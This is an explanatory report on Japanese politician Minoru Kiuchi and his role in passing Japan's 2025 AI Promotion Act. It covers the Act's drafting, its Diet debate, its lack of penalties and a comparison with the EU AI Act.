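# Minoru Kiuchi and the passage of Japan's 2025 AI Promotion Act

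## Who is Minoru Kiuchi, and what does the AI Promotion Act do?

Minoru Kiuchi is a Japanese politician of the governing Liberal Democratic Party (LDP). As a minister in Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba's cabinet, he took Japan's first law on artificial intelligence through the Diet, the country's parliament, in the spring of 2025. Later that year he became Japan's first minister for AI strategy. The law is usually called the AI Promotion Act, though its official title refers to promoting the research, development and use of AI-related technology. It commits the government to a national AI plan, sets up a headquarters under the prime minister and obliges companies to cooperate with public AI policy. It contains no penalties, but the government outlined an amendment that would add some in late 2026, a year after Kiuchi had moved to the economic and fiscal policy post.

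### Kiuchi's career

Kiuchi, born in 1965, was a diplomat before entering politics. He graduated from the University of Tokyo in March 1989 and joined the foreign ministry the following month, according to his official profile, the Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *KIUCHI Minoru*. He specialised in Germany, where he had spent his first four school years surrounded by German children, as he recalled in セキュリティ研究's *筋を通す政治家はとことん極めるこだわり派* (2010), an interview with a Japanese security magazine. The ministry later posted him to its embassy in Germany, and he interpreted for the Emperor and for prime ministers.

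He won the Shizuoka 7th district, around the city of Hamamatsu, as an independent in November 2003, then joined the LDP and the faction that backed Prime Minister Junichiro Koizumi. Two years later he broke with the party and the faction over Koizumi's central project, the privatisation of the post office, which also ran a huge savings bank and a life insurer. In the 2010 interview Kiuchi said that he had supported the plan automatically until he studied it, and then decided that the national interest and people's livelihoods came before his faction. He was still angry five years later, and spoke of bills that sold out the country.

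In the 2005 election, the party leadership ran Satsuki Katayama against him as one of the "assassin candidates" it sent into rebels' districts. He lost by 748 votes and left the party. He won the seat back in 2009, again as an independent, and returned to the LDP in 2012. He then became known there as a conservative and an advocate of expansionary fiscal policy, according to a profile by the Japanese news agency Jiji Press in Adnkronos' *Profiles of Ministers in Japan's Takaichi Cabinet II* (2025).

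His first government posts were parliamentary vice-minister for foreign affairs, from December 2012, state minister for foreign affairs (the rank just below a cabinet minister), from September 2014, and state minister for the environment, from October 2018. His record includes little technology policy. The closest post was a party job in 2017, as director of the LDP's Economy, Trade and Industry Division. In the 2010 interview, however, he suggested that Japan invest 3 trillion yen, together with private companies, in new industries and energy technology, to build up technical strength while the United States and China built up their armed forces.

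Kiuchi entered the cabinet for the first time on 1 October 2024, as a Minister of State, a cabinet minister who holds one or more policy briefs in the Cabinet Office. He had five:

- economic security, meaning the protection of supply chains, infrastructure and key technologies against foreign pressure or loss
- science and technology policy
- intellectual property strategy
- space policy
- "Cool Japan", the promotion of Japanese culture abroad

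He kept all five briefs when Ishiba formed a second cabinet that November. AI was not yet a separate brief. *ISHIBA Shigeru*, the Prime Minister's Office of Japan's list of the second cabinet, shows Kiuchi as minister for AI strategy, but he gained that title only after the Act created the office.

The AI bill went to the science and technology brief rather than economic security, apparently just because the officials who worked on AI sat there. The Cabinet Office's science, technology and innovation secretariat wrote the article-by-article briefing on the draft, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案（仮称）* (2025), for the government's legal examiners. A few weeks earlier, on 26 December 2024, Kiuchi had chaired a new meeting of the ministries concerned with AI. The minutes, the Cabinet Office's *ＡＩ戦略推進関係省庁会議（第1回）議事要旨* (2024), list him only as minister for science and technology policy. The head of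 the science secretariat was one of his deputy chairs, while the Cabinet Office's director-general for economic security was an ordinary member. The finished Act is consistent with this, since Articles 1 and 3 tie it to two older framework laws, the first of which is the Basic Act on Science, Technology and Innovation.

### How a cabinet bill becomes law

A minister in Kiuchi's position has work to do at several stages of a bill, which the Cabinet Legislation Bureau's *The law-making process* describes. The ministry in charge first writes a draft, consults the other ministries concerned and, where necessary, turns to advisory councils or public hearings. The Bureau, the government's own legal office, then examines the draft, as it does every bill the cabinet wants to introduce. It checks the draft against the constitution and existing laws and reviews its structure and wording.

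The Bureau does most of this examination before the ministry asks for a cabinet decision, although the examination formally begins after that request. The responsible minister sends the request to the prime minister only when the preliminary check is complete. If the cabinet agrees without objection, the prime minister submits the bill to either the House of Representatives (the Diet's lower house) or the House of Councillors (the upper house).

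From then on, the minister has to defend the bill in person. The presiding officer of the chamber refers it to a committee, where the minister explains the reasons for proposing it and answers members' questions. The committee votes, then the full chamber, and the second chamber repeats the procedure. The bill becomes law once both chambers pass it. It is then submitted to the Emperor, whose approval is a formality, and the state must promulgate it within 30 days of that submission by cabinet decision and publication in the official gazette. The responsible minister and the prime minister sign the law.

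### What the Act contains

The Diet enacted the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025. It was promulgated on 4 June as Act No. 53 of 2025, and most of it took effect that day. The chapters on the national plan and the headquarters came into force by cabinet order on 1 September 2025, within the three months the Act allowed. The government's English version, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related* (2025), has 28 articles in four chapters and a few supplementary provisions.

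The definition in Article 2 is very broad. It covers technology that replaces human cognition, inference and judgement by artificial means, and information systems that use such technology to turn inputs into outputs. It applies regardless of a model's size, the risk of its use or the industry deploying it. The Act therefore has no counterpart to the "high-risk" systems that carry the heaviest duties under the European Union's AI Act.

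Article 3 sets out the basic principles. Japan is to keep the ability to research and develop AI at home and to make its AI industries more competitive, on the grounds that AI is a foundation of the economy and matters for national security. Policy is to cover every stage from basic research to everyday use, and Japan is to seek a leading role in international cooperation.

The fourth paragraph of the article is the only place where the Act names particular harms. It lists three familiar ones that can result from AI work done "for wrong purposes or in inappropriate methods": easier crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement. It prescribes transparency and "other necessary measures" as the remedy. A serious accident with a highly capable system, or a loss of human control over one, would have to come under the paragraph's catch-all wording about other issues that damage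 citizens' daily lives, rights and interests.

Under Chapter II (Articles 11 to 17), the state is to promote research, open up computing facilities and data sets to researchers and businesses, train specialists, educate the public and take part in writing international norms. Most of these tasks promote AI, and only Articles 13 and 16 deal with risk.

Under Article 13, the government issues guidelines for the appropriate development and use of AI, in line with international norms. The guidelines are recommendations. Under Article 16, the closest the Act comes to supervision, the government is to gather information on AI at home and abroad, analyse cases in which wrongful or inappropriate use has infringed people's rights, and work out how to respond. Based on this, it gives guidance, advice and information to research institutes, businesses and others, or takes "other necessary measures".

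Article 16 gives officials no express power to demand documents, enter premises or order a product off the market. A company that disregards official advice has not broken an order, because the Act provides for none. Publicity may be more effective. The Cabinet Office's one-page *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization* describes the instruments as "Guidance, advice and announcement", where the translated article refers only to providing information.

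Article 18, the only article in Chapter III, requires an AI Basic Plan that sets out the government's overall policy and the measures it intends to take. The AI Strategic Headquarters drafts the plan, and the prime minister seeks a cabinet decision on it and then publishes it without delay. Any change to the plan goes through the same steps.

Chapter IV (Articles 19 to 28) establishes that Headquarters inside the cabinet. The prime minister chairs it, the chief cabinet secretary and the minister for AI strategy are the deputies, and every other cabinet minister is a member, so it is in effect the cabinet. It drafts the Basic Plan, promotes the plan's implementation and coordinates AI policy across ministries. Article 25 lets it request materials, opinions and explanations from ministries, local governments and public corporations, and, where it finds this particularly necessary, cooperation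 from anyone else. The Cabinet Office does the staff work, and the supplementary provisions add AI to that office's statutory tasks.

### Whom the Act binds

The duties differ a good deal in strength, and the difference lies in the verbs. The table follows the wording of the official translation.

| Who | What the Act requires | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| National government | "Is responsible for" making and carrying out AI policy; "is to" issue guidelines, investigate infringements of rights and adopt a Basic Plan | 4, 9–18 |
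| Local governments | Are "responsible for" measures of their own that suit their area | 5 |
| Universities and other research institutes | "Are to endeavor" to do research, spread the results, train people and cooperate with public measures | 6 |
| Businesses that develop, provide or use AI | "Is to endeavor" to become more efficient and create new industries through AI; "must cooperate" with public measures | 7 |
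| Citizens | "Are to endeavor" to understand AI better and to cooperate with public measures | 8 |

Most of the Act, then, binds the state, which has to produce a plan and guidelines. Anyone can see whether it has done so. A breach of a duty to endeavour is hard to show, because the duty requires effort rather than a particular result. Businesses are the only private group with a "must", which is to cooperate with whatever the government recommends. Their duty to endeavour concerns using AI more, and they are obliged to use it more safely only through that cooperation.

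Lawyers differ on how much Article 7 requires of businesses. In *Japan’s first AI legislation becomes law*, the international law firm White & Case writes that businesses must "comply with" policies that national or local government may create. That is stronger than the official translation. The weaker reading seems better, because cooperating with a measure that only recommends something can hardly mean more than taking it seriously. The difference is small in practice because, as White & Case also points out, the Act sets no penalty for businesses that fail in their duties. No article provides for a fine, a prison term or the loss of a licence for anyone.

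The Act does not distinguish between foreign and Japanese companies, and White & Case note that the guidelines the government issued under Article 13 in December 2025 expressly include overseas businesses.

The Act creates no new offences, but existing laws still apply to harmful uses of AI. The Cabinet Office presents the Act as an addition to "existing laws and business acts", so a person who uses an AI system to commit fraud can still be prosecuted for fraud, and copyright and privacy law apply as before.

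White & Case classes the Act as a "fundamental law", the Japanese term for a statute that sets basic policy and broad rules for a field and leaves the detail to later measures. Article 10 requires the government to take the legislative and financial steps that its AI policy needs, which the firm sees as an opening for more specific regulation. This opening has limited importance, because a Japanese cabinet can introduce a stricter bill at any time. The review clause, Article 2 of the supplementary provisions, is more direct. It requires the government to examine how the Act is working in light of international trends and social and economic change, and to act on its findings if it considers that necessary, but it sets no date for the review.

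## How did the bill become law, and what did Kiuchi tell the Diet?

The cabinet sent the AI bill to the Diet on 28 February 2025, and the upper house gave it final passage on 28 May. Most decisions about its content were made before the bill reached the Diet, and a few were made before Kiuchi's appointment. When he took over the project from his predecessor, Sanae Takaichi, two expert panels were working out what a law should contain, and Cabinet Office officials soon began drafting it. Kiuchi's role was to bring the ministries together, steer the bill to the cabinet and answer for it in parliament.

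### The panels and the officials

The older of the two panels, the AI Strategy Council, dates from May 2023. Its chairman, Yutaka Matsuo, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, later recalled that it discussed legislation more often from the end of that year. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, *第9回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2024), the papers for its meeting on 22 May 2024 included one on how to approach AI rules, and Takaichi attended as the minister responsible.

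The government then created a second panel, the AI Institutional Study Group, to work out what a law should contain. Matsuo chaired this one too. It first met on 2 August 2024, together with the council, and the prime minister of the time, Fumio Kishida, gave it four principles. One of its members, Kudo (2024), in *「政府によるAIの適正な調達と利用」に関する政策動向*, later quoted them in full. Japan's rules were to:

- balance risks against innovation, with guidelines as the base and measures in proportion to the risk
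- be flexible enough to keep up with technology and business
- work with other countries' rules and follow international guidelines
- cover the government's own purchases and use of AI

The preference for guidelines was therefore the prime minister's position two months before Kiuchi joined the cabinet.

The study group's members included law professors, practising lawyers and the head of Japan's AI Safety Institute. Others came from Fujitsu, the telecoms group NTT, the business federation Keidanren and an association of consumer advisers. Over seven meetings the group heard from 15 researchers, companies and others, according to a summary by the AI Strategy Council and the AI Institutional Study Group.

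Officials started writing the bill before the panels published their joint proposals for it in December 2024. In November the science secretariat briefed the Cabinet Legislation Bureau on a draft. The Cabinet Office briefing has sections on general provisions, basic measures, a national strategy, a headquarters and supplementary provisions, which is roughly the layout of the finished Act. The strategy and the headquarters did not have names yet, so the officials typed circles where the names would go. The contents list has no section on penalties, which suggests the officials were already planning a law without them. According to the Cabinet Office contents list, the first ten articles of the January 2025 version covered the same subjects as those of the Act, in the same order.

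The panels may still have influenced the bill, because they had been meeting since August and the officials could draw on their discussions. An early check by the Bureau is also normal. But the bill had largely taken shape by the time the public could comment on the panels' proposals.

### The draft interim report

The panels presented a draft of their interim report on 26 December 2024, at a half-hour meeting in the prime minister's office. Matsuo summarised it there, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes, *AI戦略会議（第12回）・AI制度研究会（第6回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024). Under the draft, existing laws would continue to deal with AI in areas such as medical devices and self-driving cars. For AI in general, including large general-purpose models, the state would issue guidelines based on the Hiroshima AI Process, principles the G7 agreed under Japan's presidency in 2023, and encourage companies to follow them.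 It would also investigate malicious cases and monitor the main AI companies' activities. The panels also wanted stronger central direction of AI policy.

They approved the draft without objection, though their members differed on regulation. One member, whom the minutes do not name, described deepfake investment scams, online shops that never delivered and AI phishing attacks, and asked for strict legal regulation of such fraud. Another wanted the government to rely on existing laws and guidelines, identify the gaps in each industry and only then discuss binding rules. That member praised the draft for its consideration for business, and the draft was closer to this position than to the call for strict regulation.

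A third member was concerned that companies had begun to use AI in recruitment, including tools that supposedly read emotions from applicants' faces. This member wanted ministries to check whether employers were obeying current law, enforce it, and fill any gaps with new laws or guidelines. Japan had promoted the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Those principles let people challenge AI decisions that harm them, but the member doubted that Japanese employers followed them.

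Kiuchi spoke briefly that morning, thanking the panels, saying that speed mattered for competitiveness and innovation as well as for dealing with risks, and announcing the public comment. Prime Minister Ishiba told ministers to prepare a bill along the lines of the draft report, with Kiuchi in the central role and the digital minister, Masaaki Taira, among those helping him. Ishiba also announced the AI Strategic Headquarters, so one of the Act's main provisions was government policy before the public had commented.

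### What the public comment changed

The consultation ran from 27 December to 23 January and drew 4,557 comments, which the panels discussed on 4 February. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2025), the panels' secretariat reported that about 2,000 individuals had sent a little over 4,000 of the comments, and 38 companies and other organisations had sent 340. That is an average of about two comments per individual and nine per organisation.

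About three quarters of the individuals' comments were about false information, regulation and similar subjects, but the secretariat did not say how many of them wanted stricter rules. The organisations asked the government not to go too far with investigations and third-party certification, and to keep its rules consistent with those of other countries.

The secretariat listed its changes to the report and said that they did not alter the substance, which seems a fair description. Several were updates or examples: a new American executive order, further Japanese laws that bear on AI risks (among them the Basic Act on Suicide Prevention) and an illustration of what the guidelines might contain. The secretariat also added a passage on the importance of retraining and AI literacy. The change closest to the individuals' concerns was an addition on false information. It mentioned two possible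 countermeasures that are not in the Act: a duty to tell people that a service uses AI and a duty to label AI-generated content.

Kiuchi described the result more favourably. He said the government had carefully considered how to respond to each comment, and gave the passage on retraining and literacy as an example. He said comments that had not changed the text would still inform policy. He took the number of comments as proof of how interested the public was in AI rules, and said people were calling for legislation soon. He also repeated the government's promise, which Ishiba had made in December, of a legal system that would be a model for the world.

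Some panel members still wanted more than the report offered. One argued that the state's duty to protect people's lives, property and rights could outweigh innovation in the short term. Another said the new central body would need expert staff, a proper budget and the authority to gather information quickly. This member wanted the body to publish its reasoning where possible and to have independent auditors check the sensitive parts. But nobody objected when Matsuo asked for approval, and the draft became the final interim report.

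In the minutes, Kiuchi opens both meetings, closes the February one, announces the next steps and supports the proposals. He does not propose a provision or ask for one to be changed. He may have done so in private, but according to the public record, the content came from the panels and officials did the drafting.

### From the cabinet to the final vote

The report went next to a council of ministers on innovation policy, which Chief Cabinet Secretary Yoshimasa Hayashi chaired, with Kiuchi as acting chair. According to the Cabinet Office record, the council dealt with the report on 21 February by circulating the papers, without a meeting. On 28 February, the cabinet approved the bill and submitted it to the Diet, as the lawyer and study group member Fukuoka (2025) recounts in *AI新法を読み解く*. This was only 24 days after the panels finished their report, which was possible because the officials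 had been drafting since the previous autumn. The bill went to the House of Representatives first, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025).

The governing coalition of the LDP and Komeito had lost its lower-house majority in the October 2024 election, so it needed opposition votes to pass the bill. On 18 April the lower house's Cabinet Committee passed it with support from the LDP, Komeito, the Constitutional Democratic Party (the largest opposition party) and Nippon Ishin no Kai (the Japan Innovation Party). The Japanese Communist Party and Reiwa Shinsengumi, a small left-wing party, voted against it, according to Japan Press Weekly's *JCP Shiokawa calls for banning military use of AI* (2025).

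The date is somewhat uncertain because the Cabinet Office copy of the committee's supplementary resolution is dated 24 April, and a committee normally adopts such a resolution straight after voting on the bill. The later date may be that of the vote in the full chamber.

By mid-May the bill was in the House of Councillors. Kiuchi chaired a second meeting of the ministries concerned with AI on 14 May, according to the Cabinet Office's *ＡＩ戦略推進関係省庁会議（第 2 回） 議事要旨* (2025), and the upper house took up the bill in plenary session two days later. Its Cabinet Committee adopted a supplementary resolution on 27 May, and the full house passed the bill the next day. The four parties that had supported it in the lower-house committee voted for it again, joined by the Democratic Party for the People, according to The Japan News' *Japan’s House of Councillors passes AI promotion bill* (2025). The newspaper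 does not name the opponents, but the Communists and Reiwa are not on its list of supporters.

### Kiuchi's answers

The Communist lawmaker Tetsuya Shiokawa wanted to keep AI out of the armed forces, and his party's objection had little to do with penalties or the risks of chatbots. In the committee debate he pointed to the bill's basic principles, which describe AI as important for national security. He connected them to a December 2023 agreement between Japan and the United States to research AI for unmanned aircraft that would fly alongside next-generation fighter jets. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries had since presented a concept for such an aircraft that could carry offensive weapons. A defence ministry official replied that the government had not yet decided what the drone would be able to do.

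Shiokawa also described an American military drone whose AI selects targets under only rough human instructions. He argued that a country whose constitution renounces war should not help develop such systems, and demanded a ban on AI in lethal weapons. Kiuchi answered that the government had no intention of developing fully autonomous lethal weapons. Shiokawa replied that the distinction between fully and partly autonomous weapons was irrelevant and that the government should rule out any military use of AI.

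Kiuchi's answer ruled out weapons that operate without any human control, but it did not cover Shiokawa's example, a drone that still receives human instructions. He was stating government policy, and as science minister he was in a poor position to change it. Japan Press Weekly, which is sympathetic to the Communist Party, paraphrases his reply in a single sentence, so he may have said more. The article gives no reasons for Reiwa's vote.

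On 2 June, five days after the bill passed, Kiuchi summarised the wider debate for the AI Strategy Council. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, *第14回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨* (2025), he said that the main issues had been human-centred AI, the direction of innovation policy, the use of AI by national and local government, the training of specialists, and the response to risks such as deepfakes, prejudice and discrimination. His summary does not include the questions or his answers. It also omits copyright, foreign companies and jobs, although the committees asked for action on all three.

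In the Cabinet Office's summary of the bill, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案（AI法案）概要*, the government argued that Japan needed a new law because it was behind in developing and using AI and because many Japanese people were uneasy about AI. Private investment in AI in 2023 was about $0.7 billion in Japan, which ranked 12th, compared with $67.2 billion in the United States. The other figures came from surveys by Japan's communications ministry (the first two rows of the table) and the accounting firm KPMG.

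| | Japan | United States | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals who use generative AI | 9% | 46% | 35% | 56% |
| Companies that use generative AI in their work | 47% | 85% | 73% | 84% |
| People who think current rules make AI safe to use | 13% | 30% | 39% | 74% |
| People who think AI needs regulation | 77% | 67% | 65% | 56% |

The investment figure and the first two rows support a law that promotes AI, while the last two could support a much stricter law than the one the government proposed. The government connected the two claims by arguing that Japan needed a new law to deal with risks while encouraging innovation.

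Matsuo was more optimistic when he appeared before the lower house as an expert witness. He told members that Japan had a lot of room to grow because it had made so little use of digital technology and AI so far.

### The supplementary resolutions

Both committees attached non-binding supplementary resolutions on how they wanted the government to apply the law. The lower house resolution has 15 points, and the upper house resolution, which the Cabinet Office also published, has 20. Much of the wording is identical.

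Both resolutions open by calling on the government to treat human dignity as a precondition for AI and to promote research on AI alignment, which they define as making AI act in line with human ethics, values and purposes. The Act does not use the term, so the resolutions go further than the law here. But they commit no money to the research and do not specify who should do it.

On several other subjects the upper house asked for more than the lower house had.

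| Subject | Lower-house committee | What the upper-house committee added |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes, especially of children | Strict use of existing laws, protection of victims, more requests to websites to remove illegal material, and a study of what would work better | Less of a burden on victims who file criminal complaints; education to prevent cases |
| Businesses that ignore official advice | A study of effective measures where there could be serious risks | Foreign businesses; no mention of serious risks as a condition |
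| Intellectual property and publicity rights | New legislation if necessary, in light of other countries' work | Particular attention to protecting rights holders |
| Discrimination and false information | No separate point | Research on technology that reduces them; efforts to get businesses to prevent inappropriate output |
| Jobs | No separate point | A study of AI's effects on employment, retraining, and care that efficiency gains in public services and business do not become an excuse for staff cuts |
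| Data centres | No separate point | Planning that takes account of electricity supply; information for residents about blocked sunlight and waste heat |

The point on sexual deepfakes relies mainly on existing laws. Neither committee asked outright for a new criminal offence, although the study they requested could have led to one.

Both committees told the government to consider the benefits of AI as well as its risks, to protect companies' trade secrets, and to avoid placing heavy burdens on companies it investigates. They also wanted support for Japanese-language models, because most generative AI services used in Japan were foreign. If new risks appeared that existing laws and guidelines could not handle, the committees wanted the government to consider binding rules in proportion to the risk and to act on its findings.

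The request about businesses that ignore advice concerned the bill's most obvious weakness, which was that the government would have no way to penalize them. A member of the AI Strategy Council raised the same issue at the 2 June meeting but was less concerned about it. The member accepted that the law had little enforcement power, but argued that authorities often hesitate to use harsh penalties in unclear cases anyway. Without penalties, officials and companies might be more willing to raise problems early. The member also urged the new headquarters to take on cases that fall between laws or into their grey areas.

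## Why did Kiuchi back a law without penalties, and how did he see AI's risks?

Kiuchi argued that Japan had to use more AI and deal with its risks at the same time, and that one law could do both. He made this case in short speeches to the expert panels, a briefing for foreign journalists and a statement to the press, but didn't mention penalties in any of them. The reasons for leaving penalties out come from government papers, panel members and outside observers, so his own view of that decision can only be inferred.

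### The argument for a flexible law

The government's argument started from Japan's lag in AI. The Cabinet Office summary of the bill cited figures from Stanford University's AI Index, which put private AI investment in 2023 at $7.8 billion in China, $3.8 billion in Britain and about $0.7 billion in Japan. Kiuchi also put competition first. He said that AI directly affected growth, daily life and companies' international competitiveness, and that global competition had become much more intense, according to *AI Strategic Headquarters launched with Minoru Kiuchi in charge* (2025), a translation by the Japanese science agency JST of an article from The Science News.

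If people distrust AI, they may avoid it, so reducing its risks is also a way to promote it. Cabinet Office minutes show that a panel member made this point in February 2025, warning that one serious incident could suddenly make people afraid to use AI. According to Kiuchi's briefing slides from that July, Japan must address both benefits and risks "from the perspective of strengthening the competitiveness of Japan's AI-related industries".

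The government argued that existing criminal and industry laws already dealt with many harms, so a new law only had to add what they lacked, mainly central direction, guidelines and a way to investigate new problems.

On 14 May 2025, Kiuchi told the ministries that AI changes fast and that unexpected things can happen, according to Cabinet Office minutes. He therefore asked them to keep working together to apply existing laws and guidelines and to find out how people were actually using AI. In June, a member of the AI Strategy Council gave another reason for this approach. According to Cabinet Office minutes, the member said that amending a law takes enormous effort and that rules then under discussion could be out of date by the time they took effect some years later.

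Kosterit (2025) writes in *Japan's AI Promotion Act* that the Japanese government signalled in early 2024 that it preferred strong regulation, but changed its position as major countries began to see strict rules as an obstacle to innovation. She adds that some experts think the law's lack of an enforcement mechanism is deliberate, to avoid discouraging investment.

### Do the figures support a law without penalties?

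Japan was behind in private AI investment, even allowing for the size of its economy. In 2023, the American economy was between six and seven times as large as Japan's, but American private investment in AI was 96 times as large. Britain, with a somewhat smaller economy than Japan's, attracted more than five times as much investment as Japan.

But Japan fell behind while it had no AI law, so strict AI rules cannot have caused the lag. Shoji Watanabe, a senior official in the Cabinet Office's science secretariat, gave other causes in a September 2025 presentation that he marked as including personal views. He attributed Japan's weakness in developing AI to factors including too little investment, too few specialists, a failed policy of concentrating resources on selected fields, a shortage of training data, the Japanese language and Japanese caution. He attributed slow adoption partly to people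 not seeing what AI was useful for, fear of malfunctions and a lack of IT staff in the organisations that use software.

A law without penalties does nothing about most of these causes. It may avoid making some of them worse, since the risk of a fine could make a cautious company more cautious. That argument is reasonable, but the investment figures do not show that it is true.

The link between unease and low use is also weaker than it looks. In the surveys the government cited, Japan had the lowest trust in current rules (13%) and the lowest individual use of generative AI (9%), and China had the highest of both. But Americans trusted their rules less than Germans did and still used generative AI more. Four countries are too few to show whether trust and use are linked.

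The survey finding that 77% of respondents thought AI needed regulation supports having a law, but not leaving out penalties. It does not show what kind of regulation they wanted, but people who think current rules are inadequate probably want more than recommendations.

Shuo Wang of Tsinghua University and Hiromi Yokoyama of the University of Tokyo offer a different reading in an academic review. KeAi Publishing's *Why Japan chose to promote AI rather than regulate it* summarised the review in October 2026. Their surveys found that Japanese respondents scored among the highest on tests of AI knowledge and lowest on confidence in their own understanding. Wang and Yokoyama think the reluctance is mainly a matter of trust. If so, public education, one of the Act's remedies, may do less to reduce the unease than visible and credible supervision would.

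### How the Act differs from the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, regulates uses of AI according to their risk. It bans some uses, puts heavy duties on "high-risk" ones and none on most others. It also has separate duties for the developers of general-purpose models. The Japanese Act applies the same loose duties to all AI.

| | Japan's AI Promotion Act | EU AI Act |
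|---|---|---|
| Scope | All AI, with no risk categories | Categories by risk, plus rules for general-purpose models; military systems excluded |
| Foreign companies | Not mentioned in the text, but expected to be covered | Covered if they sell AI systems in the EU or if the output is used there |
| Duties of businesses | Cooperate with public measures; endeavour to use AI to become more efficient | Avoid banned uses; for high-risk systems, manage risks, check data, keep records and ensure human oversight |
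| Enforcement | Investigation, guidance, advice and publicity | Authorities can demand documents and order a system off the market |
| Highest fines | None | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for banned uses; €15 million or 3% for most other breaches |

For large companies, the limit is the higher of the two amounts. The two laws are more similar in their treatment of foreign companies than their texts suggest. According to Chambers' legal guide *AI Regulation in Japan*, discussions in the Diet made clear that the Japanese Act should also apply to foreign companies.

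The EU has since delayed part of its law. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The first group of duties had been due to start in August 2026. The delay lends some support to a member of the AI Strategy Council who, in June 2025, noted a backlash against excessive regulation in Europe and praised Japan for holding a steady course.

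But the same amendment also made the EU law stricter by banning "nudification" apps, which use AI to make fake nude pictures of real people, and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*. The Japanese Act bans no use of AI. The Diet committees had asked for existing laws to be applied strictly to sexual deepfakes. Those laws can punish people who make or spread such pictures, but they may not cover the company that offers the tool.

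### One case under both laws: screening job applicants

Suppose a company buys an AI tool that ranks applicants by their CVs and scores their video interviews. After a year, it turns out that the tool gives women lower scores than equally qualified men.

Under the EU law, using AI to rank job applicants is high-risk. Once the postponed duties apply, the developer of a ranking tool will have to examine its data for bias, test the tool, document how it works and design it so that a person can oversee it. The employer will have to assign a trained person to oversee the tool, keep its logs and tell applicants that it is using AI. A rejected applicant will be able to ask what part the tool played in the decision. If either company breaks its duties, the authorities can fine it and take the tool off the market.

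These duties start only in December 2027. Until then, a rejected applicant in the EU has to rely on data protection and discrimination law. But if the video interview tool is meant to detect emotions from applicants' faces, the employer is already breaking the law. The EU has banned emotion recognition at work since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons, and the European Commission applies this ban to recruitment.

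In Japan, the AI Promotion Act does not require the company to test the tool, keep records or give notice before using it. The government's guidelines recommend good practice, and the company must cooperate with public measures. If the bias came to light, officials could investigate, advise the company to change or drop the tool, and publish what they found, but they could not order it to do anything under this Act.

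Japan's Equal Employment Opportunity Act already forbids employers to discriminate by sex in recruitment, whether or not they use AI. But the labour ministry enforces it mainly through advice, recommendations and, as a last resort, publishing the employer's name. Applicants also have to suspect discrimination before they can complain, which is difficult if nobody has told them that software did the scoring. The argument that existing laws already deal with the harm is therefore only partly right here, because they forbid discrimination but do little to help anyone detect it.

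### Objections to a law without penalties

The most obvious objection to a law without penalties is that companies can ignore the government. One common reply is that they will worry about their reputations. Kosterit reports that many observers expected the government to name companies that did not comply. Wang and Yokoyama, in the KeAi Publishing summary, add that Japanese ministries have long steered companies through non-binding recommendations. Voluntary guidelines can constrain companies in Japan because they care about compliance and their standing, and because organised business works closely with the ministries.

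This reply is most convincing for a large Japanese company that will need the same ministry's goodwill next year. It is less convincing for a foreign developer with few staff in Japan, and not at all for a fraudster. As the Diet committees noted, most generative AI services used in Japan were foreign, so the companies that mattered most were among those least subject to this pressure.

A member of the AI Strategy Council went further and argued that officials and companies would raise problems earlier if the law had no penalties. According to the Cabinet Office minutes, the member particularly wanted the government to take up matters so far left mostly to private lawsuits.

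The argument has some merit, because an official who only wants to ask questions needs less evidence than one who has to prove an offence, and a company may talk more freely if its answers cannot lead to a fine. But a law can require companies to answer questions and fine only those that refuse, without penalising the misuse of AI itself. Under the Equal Employment Opportunity Act, for example, an employer that fails to report to the labour ministry or reports falsely can be fined up to 200,000 yen. A similar rule for AI companies would let officials start inquiries just as early and make companies more likely to answer.

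Wang and Yokoyama caution that voluntary compliance offers weak protection against rare but very serious events. Publicity and advice come after something has gone wrong, which may be good enough for a misleading chatbot but not for a large cyberattack. Wang and Yokoyama also worry that a law built around promoting AI could make it harder to introduce binding rules later. But they note that the government revises the AI Basic Plan every year, so it can adjust its policy without amending the law. The plan cannot create penalties, though, and in November 2026 the government outlined an amendment to introduce them, according to *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026).

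Wang and Yokoyama also question how much promotion can achieve. They argue that promotion makes it cheaper for a company to try AI but does not provide the money, technical staff or managerial authority needed to replace old systems and reorganise work. Smaller companies lack these things, and the gap between them and large companies has not narrowed since the Act passed. This is an argument against relying on promotion alone, but penalties would not solve the problem either.

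### The risks Kiuchi named

Kiuchi's most complete list of AI risks comes from a briefing in Tokyo on 30 July 2025. Journalists from China, France, Indonesia, Taiwan and the United States attended, according to Foreign Press Center Japan's *Japan’s Latest Science and Technology Policy* (2025). Kiuchi (2025), in *Japan’s Latest Science and Technology Policies*, the slides for the briefing, listed:

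- easier and more sophisticated crime
- leaks of confidential information and improper use of personal data
- more sophisticated cyberattacks
- social problems caused by false information
- effects on employment
- effects on education
- copyright infringement

The list is longer than the Act's, which names only three harms, but it does not rank the risks or estimate their likelihood or severity. The slides also present AI's effect on jobs as a benefit, suggesting that it could relieve labour shortages by taking over inquiries, inspections and monitoring. Many industries in Japan are short of workers, so this view of automation is more natural there than in a country with high unemployment.

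Most of the measures in the slides were ways of finding out more. The government planned to collect information on large technology companies' safety measures, study cases in which AI had infringed people's rights and develop testing tools at Japan's AI Safety Institute. The institute had published a guide to evaluating AI safety in September 2024, and another on red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. These were government programmes that Kiuchi presented as the responsible minister.

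In the statement that JST translated, Kiuchi was more specific about two risks, AI in recruitment and sexual deepfakes, and said preliminary investigations into them had already begun. Both harm identifiable people and had come up in the Diet. His other public remarks also concern misuse by people and side effects on society more than anything an AI system might do on its own.

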